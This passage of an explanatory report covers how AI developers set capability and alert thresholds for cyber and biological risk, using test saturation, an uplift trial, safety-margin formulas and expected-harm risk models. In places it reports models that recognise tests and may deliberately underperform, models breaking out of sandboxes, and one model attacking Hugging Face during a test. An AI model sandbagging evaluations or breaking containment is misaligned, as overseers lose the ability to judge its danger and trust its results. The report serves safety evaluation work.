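As models improve, harmless ones pass more often too. If they pass 98% of the time, as dangerous ones do, the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 10% whatever the result. The test is then saturated, so passing it is not evidence of danger, and the company has lost the evidence of safety that was easiest to get.

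Anthropic had largely reached this point by April 2026. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete tests and that concluding catastrophic risk was low involved judgement calls. It also describes a change in Anthropic's policy, which now puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on assessing overall risk. The new policy took effect that February, but even the old approach would have needed new tests by then.

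The closer a proxy test is to the real task, the harder it is for harmless models to pass, so a pass is better evidence of danger. But a failure is weaker evidence of safety, because a model might fail the whole task and still help a person with the part they can't do alone. Harder tests also cost more, and in biology they usually need human participants. In Anthropic's research scenarios, for example, a score of 3 out of 10 would not be considered a pass, but the model may still have saved each participant two weeks' work.

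Failing a test is evidence that a model is safe only if the model was trying to pass. Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test and deliberately fails 30% of the time, instead of failing 2% of the time. In the example with the unsaturated proxy, the chance that a model is dangerous after a failure then rises from 0.4% to about 6%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also makes low scores less reassuring than they used to be, although a model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform on it, and Anthropic also relies on evidence from outside its formal tests, such as monitoring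 during training and reviews of internal transcripts.

### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

A randomized trial avoids several of these problems because it measures how much a model helps people do physical work, which is closer to what a threshold like CB-1 describes. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran from June to August 2025, is the largest public one on laboratory biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, both of which could use the internet. One group of 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the other 76 had no AI.

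Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques, so they resembled the people in CB-1 but had slightly less training. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that biologists commonly use in research. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

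The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through each task, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

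Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

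The result casts doubt on whether biology benchmarks measure how much a model helps novices. By early 2025, the best models outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but access to models at least as good did not clearly help novices finish the work. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Part of the gap may come from how people used the models, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

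Whether the trial shows that the models are below a threshold depends on the threshold's units and the tasks it covers. Raman and colleagues propose a limit of 25 percentage points. On the core tasks together, the AI group did 1.4 points worse, with a 95% interval from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better, so the models were clearly below that limit. But the limit applies to each relevant stage of an attack, and on growing cells the AI group did about 14 points better, with an interval from about −2 to 29, which includes 25. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the trial would not settle the matter even for the core tasks, because the interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

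The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than predicted. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

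The trial was also easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more skill with AI or a better model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert teams.

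The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Its members include all three companies that supplied the models. Funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not switch to a more flattering one afterwards.

The greatest obstacle to using such trials for thresholds is how long they take. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the newest models in the trial dated from August 2025. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. An eight-week trial that began the day Mythos 5.1 came out would have left about two weeks for analysis before the release of Mythos 5.2.

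## Alert thresholds and safety margins

An alert threshold is set below a capability threshold to give a developer time to prepare before a model is dangerous. A developer needs that time when a trial takes longer than the gap between two models. Developers also test at intervals, so a model may pass the capability threshold weeks before anyone measures it, and the test may understate what the model can do. Safeguards take more time to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. A developer that starts work when a model reaches the alert threshold should finish before any model reaches the capability threshold.

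### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) announced "early warning evaluations" with the first version of its framework and promised to run them often enough to get warning before a model reached a critical capability level. In version 3.1, Google defines an alert threshold as a flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Google may base this flag on test scores, expert assessments or other information.

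Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. That assumption is a forecast of how fast models improve, and the test result alone can't support it.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may move the alert threshold instead.

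The table shows results for two of Google's critical levels across five models. The results come from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and, for the newest model, the passages of Google's safety report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Model | Cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
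| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Alert reached | Alert not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert reached | Alert reached; Google at first could not rule out the critical level, then decided the model was below it |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert reached | Alert not reached, under a revised framework |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Alert reached | Alert not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Google "cannot rule out" that it is approaching the critical level | The same, for biological information |

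The first cyber alert came more than a year before Argon, and Google found that every model in between was below the critical level. It used the time to add safeguards, and it ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because earlier models had passed the alert threshold. But an alert threshold can give only one warning. Once every new model is above it, Google needs another way to tell whether a model is close to the critical level.

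Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the biological alert that Deep Think had triggered, although it was probably no weaker at biology. It did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a virology test. The result changed because Google revised its framework in September 2025 to assess more directly how much harm a model would add in the real world. Google DeepMind considers the new alert "more appropriately calibrated". That may be right, since a test of knowledge can overstate danger. But an outsider who saw only the alerts would have concluded that Google's models had become safer.

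The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April 2026 update but objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This objection is especially strong for a threshold that Google can move after a model has crossed it.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs three months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold, so the developer does nothing. The next test, three months later, sets off the alert, and the safeguards are ready three months after that, by which time capability has had six months to grow.

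Let *L* be the danger line, *A* the alert threshold, *D* the number of months in which capability doubles, and *T* the months that testing and response take together. Over *T* months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*). For the safeguards to be ready in time, the developer needs

*A* × 2^(*T*/*D*) ≤ *L*, so *A* ≤ *L* / 2^(*T*/*D*).

If *D* is 4 and *T* is 6, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the danger line is a time horizon of 40 hours, the alert threshold should be about 14 hours.

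If a developer counted only the three months that the safeguards take and forgot the three months between tests, it would set the alert at about 24 hours. A model with a horizon of 23 hours would pass the first test. Its horizon would reach 39 hours by the second test, almost at the danger line, and 65 hours by the time the safeguards were ready.

The margin is very sensitive to both numbers:

| | Capability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
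|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing and response take 3 months** | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| **6 months** | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| **12 months** | 16 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

An error in the estimated doubling time can therefore eliminate the safety margin. If the developer assumes that capability doubles every four months but it doubles every three, a model at the 14-hour alert threshold reaches 40 hours after four and a half months, six weeks before the safeguards are ready.

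A developer has more control over *T*, which it can shorten by building safeguards before it needs them. However, Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The researchers also recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

Sudden jumps in capability are a problem for the formula too, because it assumes steady growth and some models are much better than the last. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on Zero Energy jumped from 0% to 100% of completed runs. No alert threshold on that success rate could have given a warning, because no model that AISI tested scored between 0% and 100%. The developer would have needed an alert on an easier test, or on the number of steps a model completes.

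### Why the formula fails for percentages

The formula also needs a ratio scale, one with a true zero on which "twice as much" has a clear meaning. Hours of work and sums of money qualify, but percentage scores don't because they stop at 100%. A model that scores 60% can't double its score, and one that scores 0% would still score 0% after any number of doublings.

The formula gives contradictory answers when applied to a percentage. Suppose the danger line is a success rate of 90% and the factor is 2.8. Dividing 90% by 2.8 puts the alert at a success rate of 32%. But a 90% success rate is also a 10% failure rate, and if failures halve every four months, the alert belongs at a failure rate of 28%, which is a success rate of 72%. An alert at 32% would come far too early if failures do halve at that pace, and an alert at 72% would come far too late if the success rate grows by a factor of 2.8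 instead.

Statisticians often convert percentages into odds, which have no upper limit. A 90% success rate is odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 2.8 gives odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%. This avoids impossible scores, but it assumes that the odds of success double at a steady rate, which can be tested only against the scores of past models.

Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results show that benchmark scores can be of little use for extrapolation. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's benchmark, but it solved none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. The older set is nearly saturated, and the newer one doesn't yet have a score above zero to extrapolate from.

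### Weak elicitation and better tools

So far the margin covers only time and assumes that the test measured the model correctly. If evaluators got less out of the model than an attacker would, the alert has to be lower still. The same is true if someone later builds better tools for the same model. Let *e* be the factor by which the test understates ability, and *g* the later gain from tools. The alert then becomes

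*A* = *L* / (2^(*T*/*D*) × *e* × *g*).

If *e* is 1.5 and *g* is 1.3 (both invented values), the total factor rises from 2.8 to about 5.5, and the alert threshold for a 40-hour danger line falls from 14 hours to about 7.

The real value of *e* can be much larger. The larger token budget in AISI's shorter cyber tasks lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, which is more than twice the whole margin for six months of growth. A developer that tests with a small budget could therefore calculate its alert threshold correctly and still miss a dangerous model. But extra computation doesn't always help. In Google's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not appear more capable with Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, than without it, even with a lot of computation.

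The developer also has to avoid counting the same gain twice. If it estimated the doubling time *D* from models that each used the best tools available at the time, *D* already includes progress in tools, and *g* should cover only improvements to an existing model after its release.

Google tries to reduce both factors in the test itself. It gives the model tools and extra computation, to approximate the systems that people are likely to build with it. It also concludes that evaluations should be conservative, because others may put much more effort into getting dangerous work out of a model than Google puts into testing it. For a model with downloadable weights, *g* has to cover every tool that anyone will ever build for it.

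A safety margin can allow for poor elicitation because evaluators can estimate how much it lowers scores, for example by trying a better harness. But a model that recognises tests and underperforms on purpose could stay below any alert threshold, however low, so a wider margin would not help. The developer needs other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use or its performance on tasks that don't look like tests.

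This possibility is now part of routine assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance under a separate heading in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Mowshowitz notes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, and finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

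### How often to test

The interval between tests is part of *T*, so a commitment to test often also affects the margin. Naver, a South Korean internet company, sets one of the clearest limits on this interval among the policies in METR's survey. It tests every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of only 1.7 in three months, so the three-month limit will nearly always trigger the test first. Sixfold growth in that time would need a doubling time of about five weeks. The sixfold condition is therefore a backstop against a sudden jump, but it is loose, because a model could become five times as capable without triggering an early test. An alert threshold that had to cover such a jump would need a safety margin of a factor of five, before any allowance for response time.

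Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* used similar figures in 2024. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 gives no such figures for testing. Google now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It assesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card mentions a "fixed cadence" but doesn't give the interval, so outsiders can't calculate *T* or check whether the buffer is wide enough.

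Anthropic's commitments have changed in a similar way. Version 2.2 of its policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised to publish risk reports every three to six months. A deadline for reports is a weaker guarantee than a deadline for tests, because a report can rely on old results. In practice, Anthropic also tests new models when it releases them, and Mythos 5.2 came ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, a shorter gap than any of these intervals.

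Tests tied to a model's release can come too late. A company may use the model internally for months before customers see it, and a model that can attack networks is dangerous during those months too.

### False alarms and misses

A lower alert threshold catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. Suppose a developer tests 100 models over several years, and ten of them would reach the danger line before safeguards were ready. The figures below are invented.

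| Alert threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 hours | 9 | 1 | 36 |

The lower threshold prevents two misses and causes 27 extra false alarms, or 13.5 for each miss prevented. If a false alarm costs $10 million in tests and delays, the lower threshold is worthwhile when a miss costs more than $135 million on average.

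The best place for the alert depends on estimates of harm, which are the least certain figures in the calculation. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, but most missed models would not cause a catastrophe. If one in twenty did, and each catastrophe cost $1 billion, the average miss would cost $50 million and the higher threshold would be better. If each catastrophe cost $10 billion, the average miss would cost $500 million and the lower threshold would be much better.

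False alarms also do harm that this sum leaves out. With the 14-hour threshold, 7 of 16 alarms are real, compared with only 9 of 45 with the 7-hour threshold. Staff who see four false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously, and may also press for a higher threshold.

One remedy is to make the first response to an alarm cheap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) separates preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk. In the example, an alarm could first lead to a closer test costing $2 million, and safeguards and delays would follow only if that test confirmed the danger. If the closer test cleared every harmless model, the lower threshold would be worthwhile when a miss cost more than $27 million. However, the closer test adds to *T* and can be wrong. If it cleared one of the nine dangerous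 models, the developer would miss two instead of one.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers can also apply a margin when judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Google allows for the limits of its threat models and tests in this judgment. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards. Anthropic followed the same rule with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards.

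OpenAI has applied the rule to cyber risk at two levels, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose that level as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached it. On 7 August it announced that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, and that the pause was still in place on 18 August. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

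The pause partly replaced a safety margin. If a developer stops improving a model as soon as it reaches the alert threshold, capability doesn't grow during the response, and the margin has to cover only the time between tests. In the earlier example, an alert at 24 hours would then be low enough. But a pause is expensive, and it can't undo anything the model did before the alert. OpenAI had reason to worry about such actions, because one of its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that July.

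The gain in safety comes from acting under doubt. Suppose missing a dangerous model is 50 times as costly as protecting a harmless one unnecessarily. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile when

50*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

A company that waited until a model was more likely dangerous than not would act too late. The rule therefore requires safeguards until the company has evidence that the model doesn't need them, which also gives the company a reason to improve its tests. Under this rule, OpenAI did not have to settle exactly what GPT-5.3-Codex could do before applying safeguards to it.

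A low cut-off makes the label less informative. At 2%, a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous and one with a 97% chance are both labelled High. Customers and regulators could not tell from the February label whether OpenAI had built a model that was much better at hacking or no longer had tests that could rule this out. The second explanation becomes more common as tests saturate. The label also makes it harder to tell when models first reached the level. Researchers would need that date to estimate *D* or to check whether a given score marks the danger point.

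A company can keep most of the safety benefit and lose less information by publishing its action and its evidence separately. Google's label partly does this, because it distinguishes a model that might be at the critical level from one that is. Google also later reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had been below the critical level after all. OpenAI could add a probability to each precautionary rating, even a rough one such as "between 5% and 20%".

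Google's wording for Argon is less helpful because it doesn't show whether the model is just past the alert threshold or almost at the critical level. Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" the critical levels for cyber and biology. But an alert threshold already marks a model that may be approaching a critical level, and Google's models had been past the cyber alert threshold since 2025. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's cyber abilities, so the release was cautious despite the uncertainty.

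## Using risk models to decide where a threshold should lie

Even if an alert threshold is the right distance below a danger line, the line itself may be in the wrong place. To decide where it belongs, a developer needs to estimate how much harm an AI model with a given ability would add, and risk models supply that estimate.

### From tolerated harm to a success rate

Risk models of misuse usually start from a product of three terms. If attackers make *N* attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, and each success does harm *h*, the expected harm per year is

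*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

To place a threshold, the developer runs the same calculation backwards. If the risk tolerance allows $50 million of added harm, the yearly total has to stay within $150 million. With 10,000 attempts a year and $1 million of harm from each successful one, at most 1.5% of attempts can succeed. The threshold belongs at the test score of a model that would raise criminals' success rate to 1.5%.

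A developer that wants to release a stronger model can restrict access to it. If the model would raise the success rate to 3%, safeguards would have to prevent three-quarters of the $200 million in added harm.

A limit on the success rate isn't enough if the model also affects the number of attempts. Suppose the model makes the attack so cheap that attempts double, while the success rate stays at 1%. Criminals then do $200 million of damage a year. The model has added $100 million of that, which is twice the tolerated amount.

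### Asking experts what a test score means

Matching that 1.5% to a test score is the hard part, because nobody has data that link the two. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and including ransomware against small and large firms and sabotage of infrastructure. Each risk model has four factors, because it splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year.

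They also use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to split the chance of success into steps such as getting into a network, moving through it and extracting data. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. With five steps at 40% each, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). At 43% each, it succeeds about 1.5% of the time, and at 50% each, about 3%. In the example above, a gain of three percentage points per step would therefore use up the whole tolerance.

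Each of the nine baselines describes a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. The researchers estimated the baselines from incident data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each one. In their companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe a small test of this review, in which they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified. He objected to all three of the falsified ones.

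To estimate what AI adds, the researchers ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a given step if a certain benchmark task were the hardest the model could solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then revise them, a method known as a Delphi study. Campos and colleagues suggest asking the reverse question, such as which task a model would have to solve to add 10 percentage points to a crime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company.

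The table shows how a developer could use such answers to place the threshold in the example. The figures are invented. Task difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team needed to solve the task, as Murray and colleagues do for Cybench.

| Hardest task the model solves | Lowest plausible success rate | Best guess | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
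| 1 hour | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 hours | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 24 hours | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

Under the best-guess estimates, attackers reach a 1.5% success rate with a model that can solve tasks lasting a little over three hours. Under the highest plausible estimates, they reach it with a model that can solve one-hour tasks, and under the lowest, only with one that can solve 24-hour tasks. A cautious developer would set the threshold at one hour, but would then stop many models that are acceptable under the best-guess estimates.

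Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the study with human participants, which covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had language models simulate experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts closely matched the humans on probabilities but gave much lower figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, and so a lower total risk.

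The human and simulated experts' answers differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about harder tasks, while the simulated experts' answers were more certain than the humans', especially at high levels of capability. This makes it harder to set thresholds for future models, which depend on the answers about the hardest tasks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates suggest that the best models available at the time already increased the risk, and that a model that solved every benchmark task would increase it significantly further. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. One reason for caution is that they tied every factor to Cybench or BountyBench, including steps that depend on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. Another is that models have since come close to solving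 every Cybench task, and the experts' estimates don't extend beyond that point.

Two simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The method accounts for uncertainty about average damage but not for the rare, enormous losses that can make up most of the total. It also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier.

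### Combining different kinds of evidence

Once experts have given their ranges, a computer draws one value for every factor from a single expert's answers and calculates the yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses, which supports claims such as "if a model scores above 60% on this test, we are 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

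Murray and colleagues organise the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events and each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set and monitor thresholds. It also proposes including evidence that a benchmark score misses, such as red-teaming results and reports of real attacks. One such report describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, which is evidence about who can now carry out an attack.

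Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. AI can make these messages more realistic, tailor them to each victim, automate the infrastructure behind them and increase their number. Defenders can also use AI to counter them. The researchers aim to turn these observations into measurable variables and combine them in one estimate.

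An invented example with two events shows how the updating works. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, 12% of recipients fall for them, and if it doesn't, 4% do. The expected rate is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4% = 6.4%. The model then passes a red-team test that 90% of expert-level models pass, along with 20% of weaker ones. The chance that it writes at expert level rises to

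(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the expected rate rises to about 9.3%. If new mail filters later stop half of the messages, the rate falls to about 4.6%. With a limit of 8%, the same model would be within the limit before the test, above it afterwards and within it again once the filters were in place.

A threshold based only on a test score would have missed the effect of the filters. But the network can be wrong in ways that don't show in its probabilities. If analysts forget that criminals can also phone their victims, for example, more evidence about email will not correct the estimate. Jackson and colleagues offer their network as a way to develop thresholds and do not propose a definitive threshold.

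### A dollar estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the expected-harm formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound, because many victims never report a crime.

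They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how many extra attempts the model would cause and how often these would succeed. For ransomware against large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. They also assume that 60% of the 5,000 extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $12 billion. The table groups the ten kinds of attack by the attackers' skill, from lowest to highest.

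| Kinds of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added if the model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Zero-day exploits and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
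| Attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | Under $0.1 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what they would have with a public model. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a target for auditors to test safeguards against. They took the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. They apply it to a yearly worldwide total, most of which comes from small crimes such as password thefts that cost $10,000 each. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

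The 60% success rate comes from the model's 6 completions in 10 runs of The Last Ones. Apart from that rate and the $500 billion, nearly all the inputs are the paper's own priors, meaning estimates chosen without measurement. The paper also adjusts the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total comes to $500 billion. The 1.5% target depends on that total, and would be about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion.

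The 60% is questionable too, because The Last Ones has no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues get only 8.4% for the same kind of attack when they instead multiply the probabilities of the separate steps, using Murray and colleagues' figures for ransomware. They report this sevenfold difference as an open question. On the other hand, they count only extra attempts, and existing criminals would probably use the model as well. If those criminals' success rate against large firms also rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, ransomware against those firms would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

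Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, because nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from low-skilled crime that the test does not measure. Since even a public model that scores zero would be at about fifty times the limit, the calculation can't show where on this test a threshold should lie. Anterola and colleagues propose a floor of one full completion, which does not depend on the dollar figures.

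The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model. With downloadable weights, the added harm doubles to $136 billion. Filters on a public model reduce it to $39 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to $0.3 billion. The last figure assumes vetting removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 99.5% from the next group. If it removed 98% from both, the total would be about $1.2 billion, which exceeds the limit.

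### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues also tried the method on biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but stopped before producing an estimate. They use the same formula and divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. For cyberattacks, breach reports and simulated networks provide at least some data on each term. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate across all six stages, and casualty figures are hypothetical.

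No single biological test was independently validated, covered the whole path to an attack and was still hard enough that models did not score near the maximum. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the laboratory work, and there are no agreed AI tests for the later stages, where practical skill matters most. There were also no published expert estimates, made with a method that different companies accept, of how much AI helps at each stage.

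Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole path. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals for the results, so both differences between models could be due to chance.

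An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chances of completing each stage multiply, and doubling one of them doubles the chance of the whole attack. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.1% chance of completing everything else. A model that makes the plan certain to be right raises the total from 0.05% to 0.1%. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths per attempt rise from 500 to 1,000. Anterola and colleagues argue that help with planning may matter little while the physical stages remain very hard. This is true of the absolute chance of success, which stays very low in the example. Their argument is stronger if attackers can already plan well without the model, because then there is little left to improve.

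Murray and colleagues cite Righetti and Halstead's estimate of how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make a dangerous pathogen. Expert surveys could refine such estimates, but nobody can check the results against a record of past attacks. Anterola and colleagues chose to describe the evidence a threshold would need rather than give a number.

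### Is a rough number worse than none?

An estimate such as $67.9 billion looks more exact than the guesses behind it, a problem critics call false precision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses this problem. (The later summary of the meeting in France has the same title.) There is little incident data on harm from frontier AI, and in any field it is hard to estimate the risk of rare disasters and of dangers nobody has thought of. Information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A company could exploit this uncertainty to produce the result it wants, with an "added veneer of plausibility".

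The usual reply is that companies make an estimate even if they refuse to write it down. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already judge implicitly how much risk is acceptable when they decide what to release. Writing the estimate down lets others identify the assumptions they disagree with. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't rise at all, the researchers have to revise the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

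I think the reply refutes the claim that developers should not estimate risk at all. But a company could still choose inputs that produce the estimate it wants, and a published number may persuade people who would have questioned a vague assurance. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each step of the estimate to a different outside assessor. Assessors who see only one step would find it harder to steer the total towards a desired result.

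Whether an uncertain number is precise enough also depends on the decision, because a decision that comes out the same under very different assumptions doesn't need an exact figure. Anterola and colleagues point out that a public model adds more than $1 billion of harm at every baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if defenders use AI to cancel out all the added low-skilled crime, about $18 billion of added harm remains.

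But these checks change one assumption at a time. Suppose the baseline is $100 billion, defenders cancel out the low-skilled crime, and attacks on large firms succeed 8.4% of the time instead of 60%. The added harm is then about $0.55 billion, below the limit. All three are unlikely to hold together, but the conclusion is still less secure than the separate checks suggest. To account for such combinations, Murray and colleagues' method varies all the inputs at once, a step that Anterola and colleagues left for later work.

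### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

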